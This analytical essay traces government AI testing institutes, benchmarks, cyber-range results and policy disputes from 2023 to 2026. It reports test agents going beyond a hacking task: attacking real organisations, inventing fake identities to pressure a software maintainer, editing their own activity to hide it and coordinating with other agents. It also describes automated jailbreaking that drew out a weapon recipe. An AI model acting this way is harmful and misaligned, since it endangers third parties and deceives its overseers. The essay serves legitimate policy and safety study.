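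*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that a model's measured safety changed with its scaffold, the software that organises its work, and with the format in which it had to answer. The researchers suggested that developers may train models to behave safely under standard test conditions, so the behaviour weakens when those conditions change. They could not confirm this because they had not seen the training data.

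They also found that developers had responded unevenly. Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, began testing for dangerous capabilities with scaffolds in place. The companies did not do the same for the ordinary safety benchmarks they publish with their models, and neither NIST's guidance on benchmarks nor the EU's AI Act requires it. The version problem has therefore shrunk most for the hazards the institutes care about most, and least for bias and truthfulness.

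Official guidance may have a similar gap for finished products. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports an audit in which access to a search engine changed models' answers in ways that accuracy scores did not capture. The paper recommends that evaluators routinely check how consistent the answers are, which sources they draw on and whether safeguards hold. It warns that testers following CAISI's draft guidelines would miss all of this if they relied on API access and looked only at accuracy.

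According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), the usual safety evaluations examine isolated questions and answers, although safety depends on who is asking and why. Britain's AISI moved somewhat in this direction in June 2026, when it released RealityTest, a benchmark that checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Its designers based the questions on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. This makes the sample of questions more realistic, as the 0.3% calculation requires, but the benchmark still does not measure what happens to users who get a false answer.

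Progress on powers has been slower. The British institute can advise a developer to fix a dangerous model and warn ministers about it, but it still cannot make a company hand over a model or withhold one from release.

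## Late 2024 to 2026: the reply that testing gave governments knowledge of their own

Someone who accepts every objection in *Safety first?* can still think that governments were right to begin by testing models. The argument for this concerns state capacity. Officials who cannot measure a technology have to take the word of the companies that sell it, and they will struggle to write good rules for it or to notice when a company breaks them. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, made part of this case in November 2024, when Oliver Ilott was the British institute's director and Jade Leung its chief technology officer. Other parts come from the institute's founders and from Araujo and colleagues, who were sympathetic to the institutes but also collected objections to them. Put together, the argument has four premises:

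1. In 2023, governments knew too little about frontier models to regulate them well.
2. They could start testing without waiting for a new law.
3. Testing attracted skilled people whom governments would otherwise have struggled to hire.
4. The tests produced knowledge that later rules would need.

If these premises hold, testing was a sensible first step, even though a test cannot prove a model safe.

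### What officials knew in 2023

The department clearly lacked expertise, as Ian Hogarth had found only one researcher there with experience in frontier AI. The Star traced the institute to a meeting that year in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating, with profound implications for jobs and national security. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," he said.

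A prime minister with almost no experts of his own learned from three of the people building the technology how fast it was moving. Defenders of the institute can fairly say that they wanted to end this dependence. The meeting also supports the critics a little, because a company can influence a public agenda without lobbying. In the recollection that The Star printed, the executives did not ask for government tests, but they did help to define the problem that the institute then set out to measure.

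Ilott and Leung's answer to such dependence was that the government should measure the risks directly. People feared that models might assist cyberattacks, resist human control or manipulate whole populations, so the government should test whether they could. A government that does its own measuring can find out whether executives have exaggerated a danger or are right about it.

### Starting without a law

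Araujo and colleagues thought the institutes benefited from having no regulatory powers. Agencies that allocate budgets or welfare payments need elaborate procedures to show that they are fair. A small technical body can do without most of these, and can stay out of political fights over how strictly to treat the industry.

The British record supports their claim about speed. By 5 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit and less than ten months after the launch of the Taskforce, AISI reported that it had begun to test models before release. Outsiders could not confirm this at the time, and in April Politico reported that companies were not cooperating, which the institute denied. Better evidence came in June, when Anthropic disclosed that the British institute had evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute did not sign agreements with Anthropic and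 OpenAI until August. The two institutes then published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

The British institute tested 16 models in its first year. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director at the time, put the total above 30 by December 2025. Neither figure shows how many models companies handed over before release, because the institute also tests models that are already public.

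Araujo and colleagues also thought that government bodies could negotiate access more easily than private evaluators because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. If so, companies cooperated partly because a law might follow, which weakens the claim that testing needed no law. The British government promised a law in 2024 but has not passed one, and the threat becomes less believable each year without it.

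### Staff, money and tools

The institute did attract skilled people. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and had more than 30 people on its technical team by May. Staff other than senior leaders can earn at most £145,000 a year, and The Star reported that many had turned down packages worth millions at AI companies. Some described the job as a government "tour of duty".

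The British government has also funded this more heavily than any other. In May 2026, The Star put its total backing at £360 million. The AI Security Institute also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column in Mint, urged King Charles to recommend the institute to the AI executives he had just met, who were asking governments for help with their riskiest systems.

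It is harder to say whether testing attracted the staff. Araujo and colleagues wrote only that the technical focus "may have contributed". Some researchers probably came to work on unreleased models. Others may have come for the mission or the prime minister's backing, which a regulator could also have offered. The American institute had much the same testing mandate, but in 2024 it had about a dozen staff and far less money. Money and political support therefore explain at least as much of Britain's success as the choice of method.

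Araujo and colleagues recorded two objections to the institutes' close ties with industry. Officials who depend on good relations with a company may go easy on it, and a comfortable voluntary arrangement may weaken support for effective regulation. They recommended that the institutes be transparent and leave regulation to other agencies, but admitted that a single agency with the expertise and regulatory powers might write technically better rules.

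To avoid a conflict of interest, Hogarth gave up holdings that included an early stake in Anthropic. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The Star reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion. Few of the institute's researchers have given up anything like that, but when their terms end, the obvious next employer is a company whose models they have been testing.

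The institute is most independent in its tools. In April 2024 it began giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and it has since added tools for isolating dangerous tests and for studying how to control AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Other governments and some leading developers use Inspect, so those companies now rely on the government for some of their testing software.

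### Findings and repairs

Besides benchmarks and red teaming, the institute runs human uplift studies, which test whether AI makes novices or computer science students more successful at a harmful task. Ilott and Leung compared these studies to randomised trials. The studies partly answer the complaint that institutes ignore the user, but their participants stand in for attackers, and the institute has no equivalent study of users like the parent with the medical app.

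The clearest effect of the tests has been on safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The Star's reporter watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it declined, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the weaknesses it finds and then report back.

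Beaumont wrote that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Some were new universal jailbreaks, which get round a model's safety rules on almost any subject. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the companies had already tested their own models, so the government's testers were not just repeating that work, as some critics had predicted in 2023 they would.

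Beaumont did not say how many of these flaws the companies had fixed, and he named no model that a company had delayed releasing because of them. He also reported that an exercise with the security firm Grey Swan had found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, but the number means little unless we know how serious they were.

The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving but that its testers could still bypass them in every system they had tried, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). The UK government says that the institute's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems. This is plausible where companies fixed flaws that testers had reported. It is less clear how much the findings contributed to the general improvement, because developers had their own reasons to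 make their models harder to abuse and would have done some of this work anyway.

### The tests of Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's most widely noticed results concern Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

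Each challenge tests a separate skill, whereas a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. The institute had therefore built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps to take over a company's network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the part with ordinary office computers.

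AISI acknowledged that the ranges had no human defenders and lacked some common security software, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended companies once someone had given it access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts.

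Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, explained that Anthropic gave its chosen partners an April version of Mythos Preview that was much stronger than an earlier one. The British institute's first results therefore seem to have understated the capabilities of the model that businesses were receiving, a kind of mismatch the Ada Lovelace Institute had warned about in 2024. But Epoch AI also credited tests of the stronger version, including the British institute's, with correcting the impression that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Continuing access allowed the institute to correct its own mistake within weeks.

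The May results also covered the speed of progress. The institute estimates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute thought this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

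These estimates are rough. The institute had timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on guesses for the rest. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. But the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model was left out, and the institute got 4.2 months when it applied the same method to METR's separate data on software tasks.

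For a minister, the trend is probably more useful than any single score, because it affects how quickly hospitals and banks need to improve their defences. The institute passes its findings to the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to businesses. The trend matches METR's data, which is good evidence that it is real. But the match also shows that a non-profit can measure something similar, so the case for a government institute must also include secure handling of dangerous results and direct contact with the people who protect the country's networks.

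### Agents that went beyond the test

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had given seven models a hacking challenge and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken actions against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which accounted for 43 of the 122 runs, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

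In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project that other people use. It researched the project's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with agents on the same task, and later agents reused its accounts.

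The institute found no evidence of real harm, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the agents' activity had begun on 25 July, and staff had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' filters against hacking. They had also misconfigured some of the instructions, so the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the rules. AISI did not think this fully explained the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it.

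Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quoted no one who disputed the main facts, and noted that the agents had used internet access the institute gave them rather than breaking out of its isolated test system. The incident supports the claim that testing produces knowledge, since the institute had never seen an agent do this to real people unprompted. It is weaker evidence that a government had to do the testing, because two weeks earlier, in tests run by OpenAI, agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

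The institute handled the aftermath in a way that could not be expected of every company. It published its own errors, said that it could not estimate how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, and planned an independent review by METR. In September, two months after the incident, it reported that in simulations, which did not expose real people to the danger, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this type more often than the company's earlier models.

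The incident also shows that government testing can create risks. The public was relying on a volunteer to be suspicious of a stranger's code, and the institute admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. A body that tests the most dangerous models with their protections removed also needs supervision.

### The European AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). But its evaluation unit was small, with 36 people a few days before the powers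 took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

| | British institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Planning began | April 2023, as the Taskforce | 2021 |
| Body opened | November 2023 | 2024 |
| Testing or powers began | Pre-release tests by February 2024 | Power to evaluate models from August 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 36 in the evaluation unit |
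| Funding | £66 million a year | €46.5 million to set up |
| Can demand access to a model | No | Yes |
| Can punish a company | No | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

On these dates, the statutory route was about two and a half years slower. Some of the delay was deliberate. Soares (2026) explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The European law also covers far more than frontier models, and the parts closest to what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted have taken longest. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product.

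The British institute was first to run tests, but the AI Office was first to get the right to demand a model. Britain could have passed a law while its institute was testing, as Ilott and Leung expected it to. The comparison therefore supports starting to test early, but does not show that a government has to choose between testing and legislation.

The Commission's list of large-scale risks from advanced models closely resembles the institutes' test subjects. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). It adds threats to fundamental rights. This does not prove that the EU copied the institutes, because both could have drawn on Shevlane and colleagues, who had listed most of the same dangers in May 2023. But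 the AI Office and the American institute did begin a technical dialogue in July 2024, and Araujo and colleagues expected the Office to reach the front of the field only by working with the British and Americans.

Enforcing the law certainly requires the kind of testing the institutes do. Companies must carry out "state of the art" model evaluations, and a regulator cannot enforce that requirement without knowing what a good evaluation looks like. The Office has a panel of 60 independent experts for this, and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, from the University of Oxford. It can also use Inspect, which is available to anyone. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 28 governments and other partners agreed that models should not have certain dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and only tests can show whether a model has them.

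But the law also lets the Office obtain information that the British institute's tests cannot provide. The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate a model itself.

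By contrast, The Star reported in May that the British institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained. The institute now says that its collaborations give it "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if companies share some details with some staff, but in either case the companies decide what to share.

It is too early to judge how well the Office will use its powers. A Commission official told Soares the Commission wanted a "constructive dialogue" with companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that signed a letter urging the Commission to use its powers early, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). With 36 evaluators, the Office may depend for some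 time on tests that companies pay for or other governments run.

### Measuring and acting

A government that knows a model is dangerous may still be unable to act. After testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the British institute advised businesses to install security updates, control who can log in and keep proper records of activity. The advice was sound, but it was addressed to the possible victims, and Anthropic alone decided who could use the model. Defenders of the institutes can correctly answer that a regulator without testers would not have known what to warn people about, which is a reason to have both testers and a regulator.

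The knowledge also reaches fewer people than the phrase "state capacity" suggests. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Ilott and Leung explained that the results often contain sensitive material. That is a good reason to keep a recipe for anthrax secret, but a less convincing one for withholding which companies had weak safeguards, since a hospital choosing a product would want to know.

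A foreign government can also take the access away. The White House did so for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, interrupting Britain's early knowledge of frontier models even though the companies had been willing to provide it.

Even if the interruption had lasted, Britain's institute would have kept its staff, tools and secret test questions, and it could have tested each model after its public release. It can also test open-weight models without asking permission, because developers publish them for anyone to download. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

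That gives a rough idea of how useful early access is. At the February estimate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a delay of four to seven months equals about one doubling, or somewhat more, in the length of the attacks that models can carry out. A country could tolerate that delay when models were poor at hacking, but it is much more serious when a model can take over a company's network and the developer may never release it publicly.

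The American centre stopped publishing its research in 2026 although no company had withdrawn its cooperation, which suggests that a testing body can also lose capacity in other ways. A law that compels companies to share models would not protect a testing body from its own government unless it also guaranteed the body's budget and independence.

In 2024, Ilott and Leung called the promised statutory footing "a critical step towards giving us the power and independence required", and did not claim that the voluntary arrangement was enough. The government has since given the institute much more money but has not put it on a statutory footing.

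## 2025: from safety to security, and AI Now's objection

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Peter Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The same day he published an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of its models in public services. Similar agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the end of the year. In June the US administration renamed its own institute. The AI Now Institute, which in 2023 had argued against relying on audits, then accused developers of changing what "safety" meant.

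### What changed in Britain

Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology. He wanted the institute to concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He created a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

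The institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech". Kyle pointed to the Fairness Innovation Challenge and to his department's work on AI assurance, which means checking AI systems for the people who buy or use them. He kept the risk that people might lose control of AI within the institute's remit. Citing the international report that Yoshua Bengio leads, he warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals.

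Officials played down the change. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth said that it had focused on security from the start. A spokesperson told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". But the institute's founding document had planned tests for bias, and The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore social harms like bias and misinformation along with the most extreme risks. The spokesperson may have been describing how staff spent their time, in which case the renaming stopped little existing work but ended a commitment that critics could have held the government to.

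Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who co-wrote *Safety first?*, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, argued that security and transparency support each other. He said that if the government stopped asking what data companies used to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the largest internet platforms.

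The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the institute worried too much about risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti, the think tank's head of digital policy for Britain and the EU, proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using AI, a role close to the one ministers had planned for the Taskforce in April 2023. She agreed with the department that the institute had always concentrated on extreme risks. So one of the people keenest to see companies adopt AI did not think the testing programme helped industry, or at least not in the way she wanted.

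It is unclear who wanted the name change. The subjects Kyle emphasised were the ones developers already tested for, but they were also what the new American administration cared about. Britain had joined the United States that week in refusing to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. Neither the letter nor the press release contains evidence that a company asked the government to drop bias as a subject.

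### The agreements with developers

Kyle and Dario Amodei signed the first agreement, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the day before the Munich announcement. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed five months later, and its *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) in December. Each covers both the institute's research and the government's hopes of using the company's products.

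| Company | Terms on the institute | Terms on using the company's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | To "continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks | Improving how citizens get government information and services online |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | May include "a new technical information sharing programme" | Possible projects in justice, defence and security, and education |
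| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | "priority technical access to its frontier models" | A possible "Gemini for Government", and a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum |

All three documents describe themselves as "voluntary, not legally binding". OpenAI called its undertakings "non-binding commitments to explore". The limits of such promises became apparent during the 17-day interruption in access in autumn 2026. In September the institute disclosed that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute's scientists were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country reliant on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI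 models, minister says*.

The department that runs the institute is therefore also a prospective customer of the companies the institute tests. Google DeepMind and the department agreed that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in competing for contracts, which protects rival bidders. None of the agreements addresses the risk that a department hoping for investment or better public services would be reluctant to publish bad test results. The department has since chosen Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers.

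There is some evidence that this has not made the testers more lenient. In its 2026 incident report, the institute attributed most of the agents' actions against real people to one of Anthropic's models. But outsiders can judge only the results the institute publishes.

The OpenAI agreement also weakens the government's answer on bias. Tech Policy Press's *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech With New OpenAI Partnership* objected that algorithms in areas like justice had already proved inaccurate and were likely to repeat harmful bias. The department named justice as one of the possible uses for OpenAI's technology five months after telling its testing institute not to focus on bias, so someone else in government would have to check for it.

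The institute's work still included some social questions after its remit narrowed. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described how Google DeepMind's cooperation with the institute would expand from testing into joint research. One subject is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model follows instructions correctly but acts against a person's wellbeing. Another is the effect of AI on jobs, which the partners plan to study by simulating real tasks and having experts score the results.

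This research could answer some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaints that users were ignored, but it also raises the question of agenda capture. Isaac and Larter said that the work on wellbeing would build on Google DeepMind's own research, which had helped to define the subject, and that the company would share proprietary models and data. A public body can do good work on those terms, but it will find it harder to pursue a question the company would rather avoid, such as whether a product should be sold to lonely teenagers at all.

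### The American centre's new role

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, went further than Kyle in describing the institute as a service to companies. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of 3 June 2025, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He made CAISI, as the institute was now called, industry's main contact in the federal government.

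CAISI's tests, still voluntary for developers, would concentrate on "demonstrable risks". It would also help industry to write voluntary standards, examine foreign systems for backdoors and foreign influence, and "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The last task is unrelated to finding out whether a model is dangerous, and it meant that the same office would test American models and argue against other countries' rules for them. CAISI was given this role two months before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply.

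Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned to make the institute permanent, thought the institute's core mission had survived under a new name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed this to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. By contrast, Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, thought the government had shifted its priorities from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competition.

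MacKenzie was right about the tests, since the centre kept its agreements and its work on cyberattacks and weapons. Carvao's reading fits the rest of the statement better. Lutnick did not mention loss of control, which Kyle had deliberately kept, and he named industry rather than the public as the group the centre would serve. His statement is the most direct official support for the critics' view that testing suits developers, but it came 18 months after the institute's founding and shows what a new administration wanted from it.

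In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom, the two governments later agreed to advance the partnership between their institutes towards a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They planned to exchange staff and work on standards for measuring models.

### Risk thresholds and who sets them

Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, wrote the AI Now Institute (2025) statement on the British renaming. She had led Trail of Bits' work for the British Taskforce in 2023. She welcomed signs that the British institute might investigate the risks of using frontier models in defence, where adversaries could extract the sensitive data used to train them. But she warned against "superficial scrutiny that gives these systems a clean chit" (a clean bill of health) and asked for independent evaluation "insulated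 from industry partnerships".

In April, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) gave the technical reasons for AI Now's objection in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argued that AI developers and AI safety organisations had borrowed terms from safety engineering and loosened their meaning, a practice the two authors called "safety revisionism". The paper is about military AI, but much of its argument applies to any use in which a failure can kill.

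They took their account of the older discipline from Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who pioneered the numerical analysis of risk. Starr distinguished risk tolerance, the amount of risk a society or a person will accept, from a risk threshold, the level above which somebody has to act. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. In his view, engineers in a democracy estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives decide how much is acceptable.

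Once they have a threshold, engineers can calculate how reliable a protective device needs to be. Khlaaf and Myers West used safety integrity levels, or SILs, to show what such a requirement looks like:

| Level | Chance that the protection fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
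| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would reach a dangerous level once every 10 years, and the public will accept an explosion once in 5,000 years. The tank needs a safety valve that cuts the risk by a factor of 500, so the valve may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, or 0.2%, which is SIL 2.

Khlaaf and Myers West complained that no legislature or international body had decided how much risk from AI was tolerable, and that developers had set their own limits instead. They thought companies used fears of extinction and of losing a race with China to justify putting models into military systems where ordinary safety standards would not allow them.

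The SIL table also gives an idea of how much testing the medical-advice app described earlier would need to meet a real threshold. A clean run of 1,000 questions puts the failure rate below about 0.3%, within the SIL 2 range. Testers would need about 3,000 clean answers in a row to show SIL 3 and about 30,000 to show SIL 4, all to questions typical of what parents ask. The comparison is loose, because engineers use SILs for protective devices and do not rely on testing alone to award them.

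Safeguards against misuse do much worse. The British institute's testers had found a way round them in every system they tested. If each determined attack counts as one occasion when the safeguards must work, they would not reach SIL 1.

### Safety cases, red teaming and aircraft

In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined operating environment. Regulators often base approvals on safety cases. The case for the chemical tank would start from the limit of one explosion in 5,000 years, cover the ways the valve could fail, and include test records and maintenance rules that address each one.

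According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Google DeepMind reversed this order. Its Frontier Safety Framework described basing the target for a model's robustness on a safety case, whereas engineers set the target first and then use the safety case to show that they have met it. A company that bases the target on its own argument also decides how much risk other people should bear.

They also objected that developers had not defined or quantified the terms in the claims such cases are meant to support, for example that a model will not autonomously try to undermine its developer's safety measures or cause a "large-scale catastrophe". An assessor would need to know whether "not" means never, or less than once in a million uses.

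Red teaming has also changed meaning. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its staff notice and respond. AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful answers, which they then train it not to give. Khlaaf and Myers West thought the nearest proper equivalent was boundary testing, in which engineers give a system extreme inputs to uncover unknown failures. But they said no such test can support a claim of safety unless the testers know where people will use the system. They also said the safeguards produced by red teaming had repeatedly proved brittle.

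Their main analogy is aircraft type certification, which one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees had also recommended as an example. Authorities approve each design against specific airworthiness requirements, which depend on where and how the aircraft will operate. By the same reasoning, a model's scores on puzzles and generic tasks cannot show that it is fit to gather intelligence or choose military targets. For example, Khlaaf and Myers West cited reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, despite evidence that such models are inaccurate in Arabic.

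They said little about the British institute. After criticising Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that assessed models by their general capabilities, they wrote that the institute had taken a similar approach. They also cited its post on safety cases among the frameworks that replace traditional safety claims with claims about capabilities. They did not examine any of its tests, and Kyle's letter describes the institute's work with defence scientists as assessing what models can do, not approving weapons. Their criticism would apply fully only if someone in the armed forces treated the institute's results as an approval, which is what Khlaaf was warning against with the phrase about a clean chit.

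The paper's weakest point is its description of dangerous capabilities as speculative. A year after publication, Mythos Preview could complete most of the British institute's expert-level hacking challenges. The paper's objection about thresholds has held up much better, because Britain still has no publicly agreed level of hacking ability at which a developer must keep a model off the market.

### Evaluating a model that has no single use

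AI Now still supported evaluating AI. In AI Now Institute's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models*, its co-executive director, Sarah Myers West, called for tests tailored to the ways people use AI in their daily lives. She noted that regulators test a drug for a specific illness, dose and type of patient. The institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) had already studied the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of scrutiny before a product reaches the market, drawing lessons from it without proposing to copy it. This position is consistent with AI Now's 2023 chapter on audits.

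The obvious reply is that a general-purpose model, unlike a drug or an aircraft, has no defined use to test. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes this difficulty in testing for fairness. Many uses are unforeseen when a developer builds the model, so evaluators cannot sensibly require a set outcome, such as one group's selection rate being at least 80% of another's. The paper instead recommends that companies disclose how they have adapted and supplied a model, and that evaluators test it with different inputs and designs.

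The AI Now Institute conceded most of this in January 2024, before anyone used it as an objection. It wrote that the FDA's method applies most directly to finished applications, and that applying it to foundation models presented "potentially intractable challenges" because nobody could list every possible harm in advance. Both sides therefore accept that a general-purpose model could never pass anything like type certification. AI Now concludes that regulators should assess the application, while defenders of the institutes think someone should still test the model for the hazards that can be named.

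AI Now's position is the stronger one for military targeting and medical advice. A model may have no single use, but an army or a hospital that buys one has a particular job in mind and can specify how often the system may fail. This also applies to the GOV.UK assistant, because the department knows that its first users will be people looking for work. An evaluator could check whether the assistant tells them about the support they are entitled to. Khlaaf's conditions would require that evaluator to be independent of the department's partnership with Anthropic.

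Some researchers at the companies are also dissatisfied with current tests. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), who included staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, called the existing arrangements insufficient for understanding how AI performs and how safe it is in real use. The divide between industry and critics of benchmarks is therefore less clear than AI Now's account suggests.

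The aircraft analogy fails for harmful uses that nobody would submit for approval. A thief who uses a model to break into a bank does not apply for a certificate, so officials can examine only the model beforehand.

The institutes' hacking tests are also less abstract than the general benchmarks that Khlaaf and Myers West criticise. The British institute tests models on simulated networks, which are a defined setting, though one for misuse. Khlaaf and Myers West accepted that combining capability tests with systematic safety analysis could be constructive.

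AI Now's work on drugs suggests a way to connect the two kinds of assessment. According to the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do*, the FDA already has some control over firms that supply components to drug makers. It uses drug master files, in which a supplier can give the agency confidential details that a drug maker's application then relies on. A model developer could file its training data, test results and known failures in the same way. The regulator would consult the file when a company applied to sell a medical app built on the model, so the app maker would not have to discover the model's weaknesses alone.

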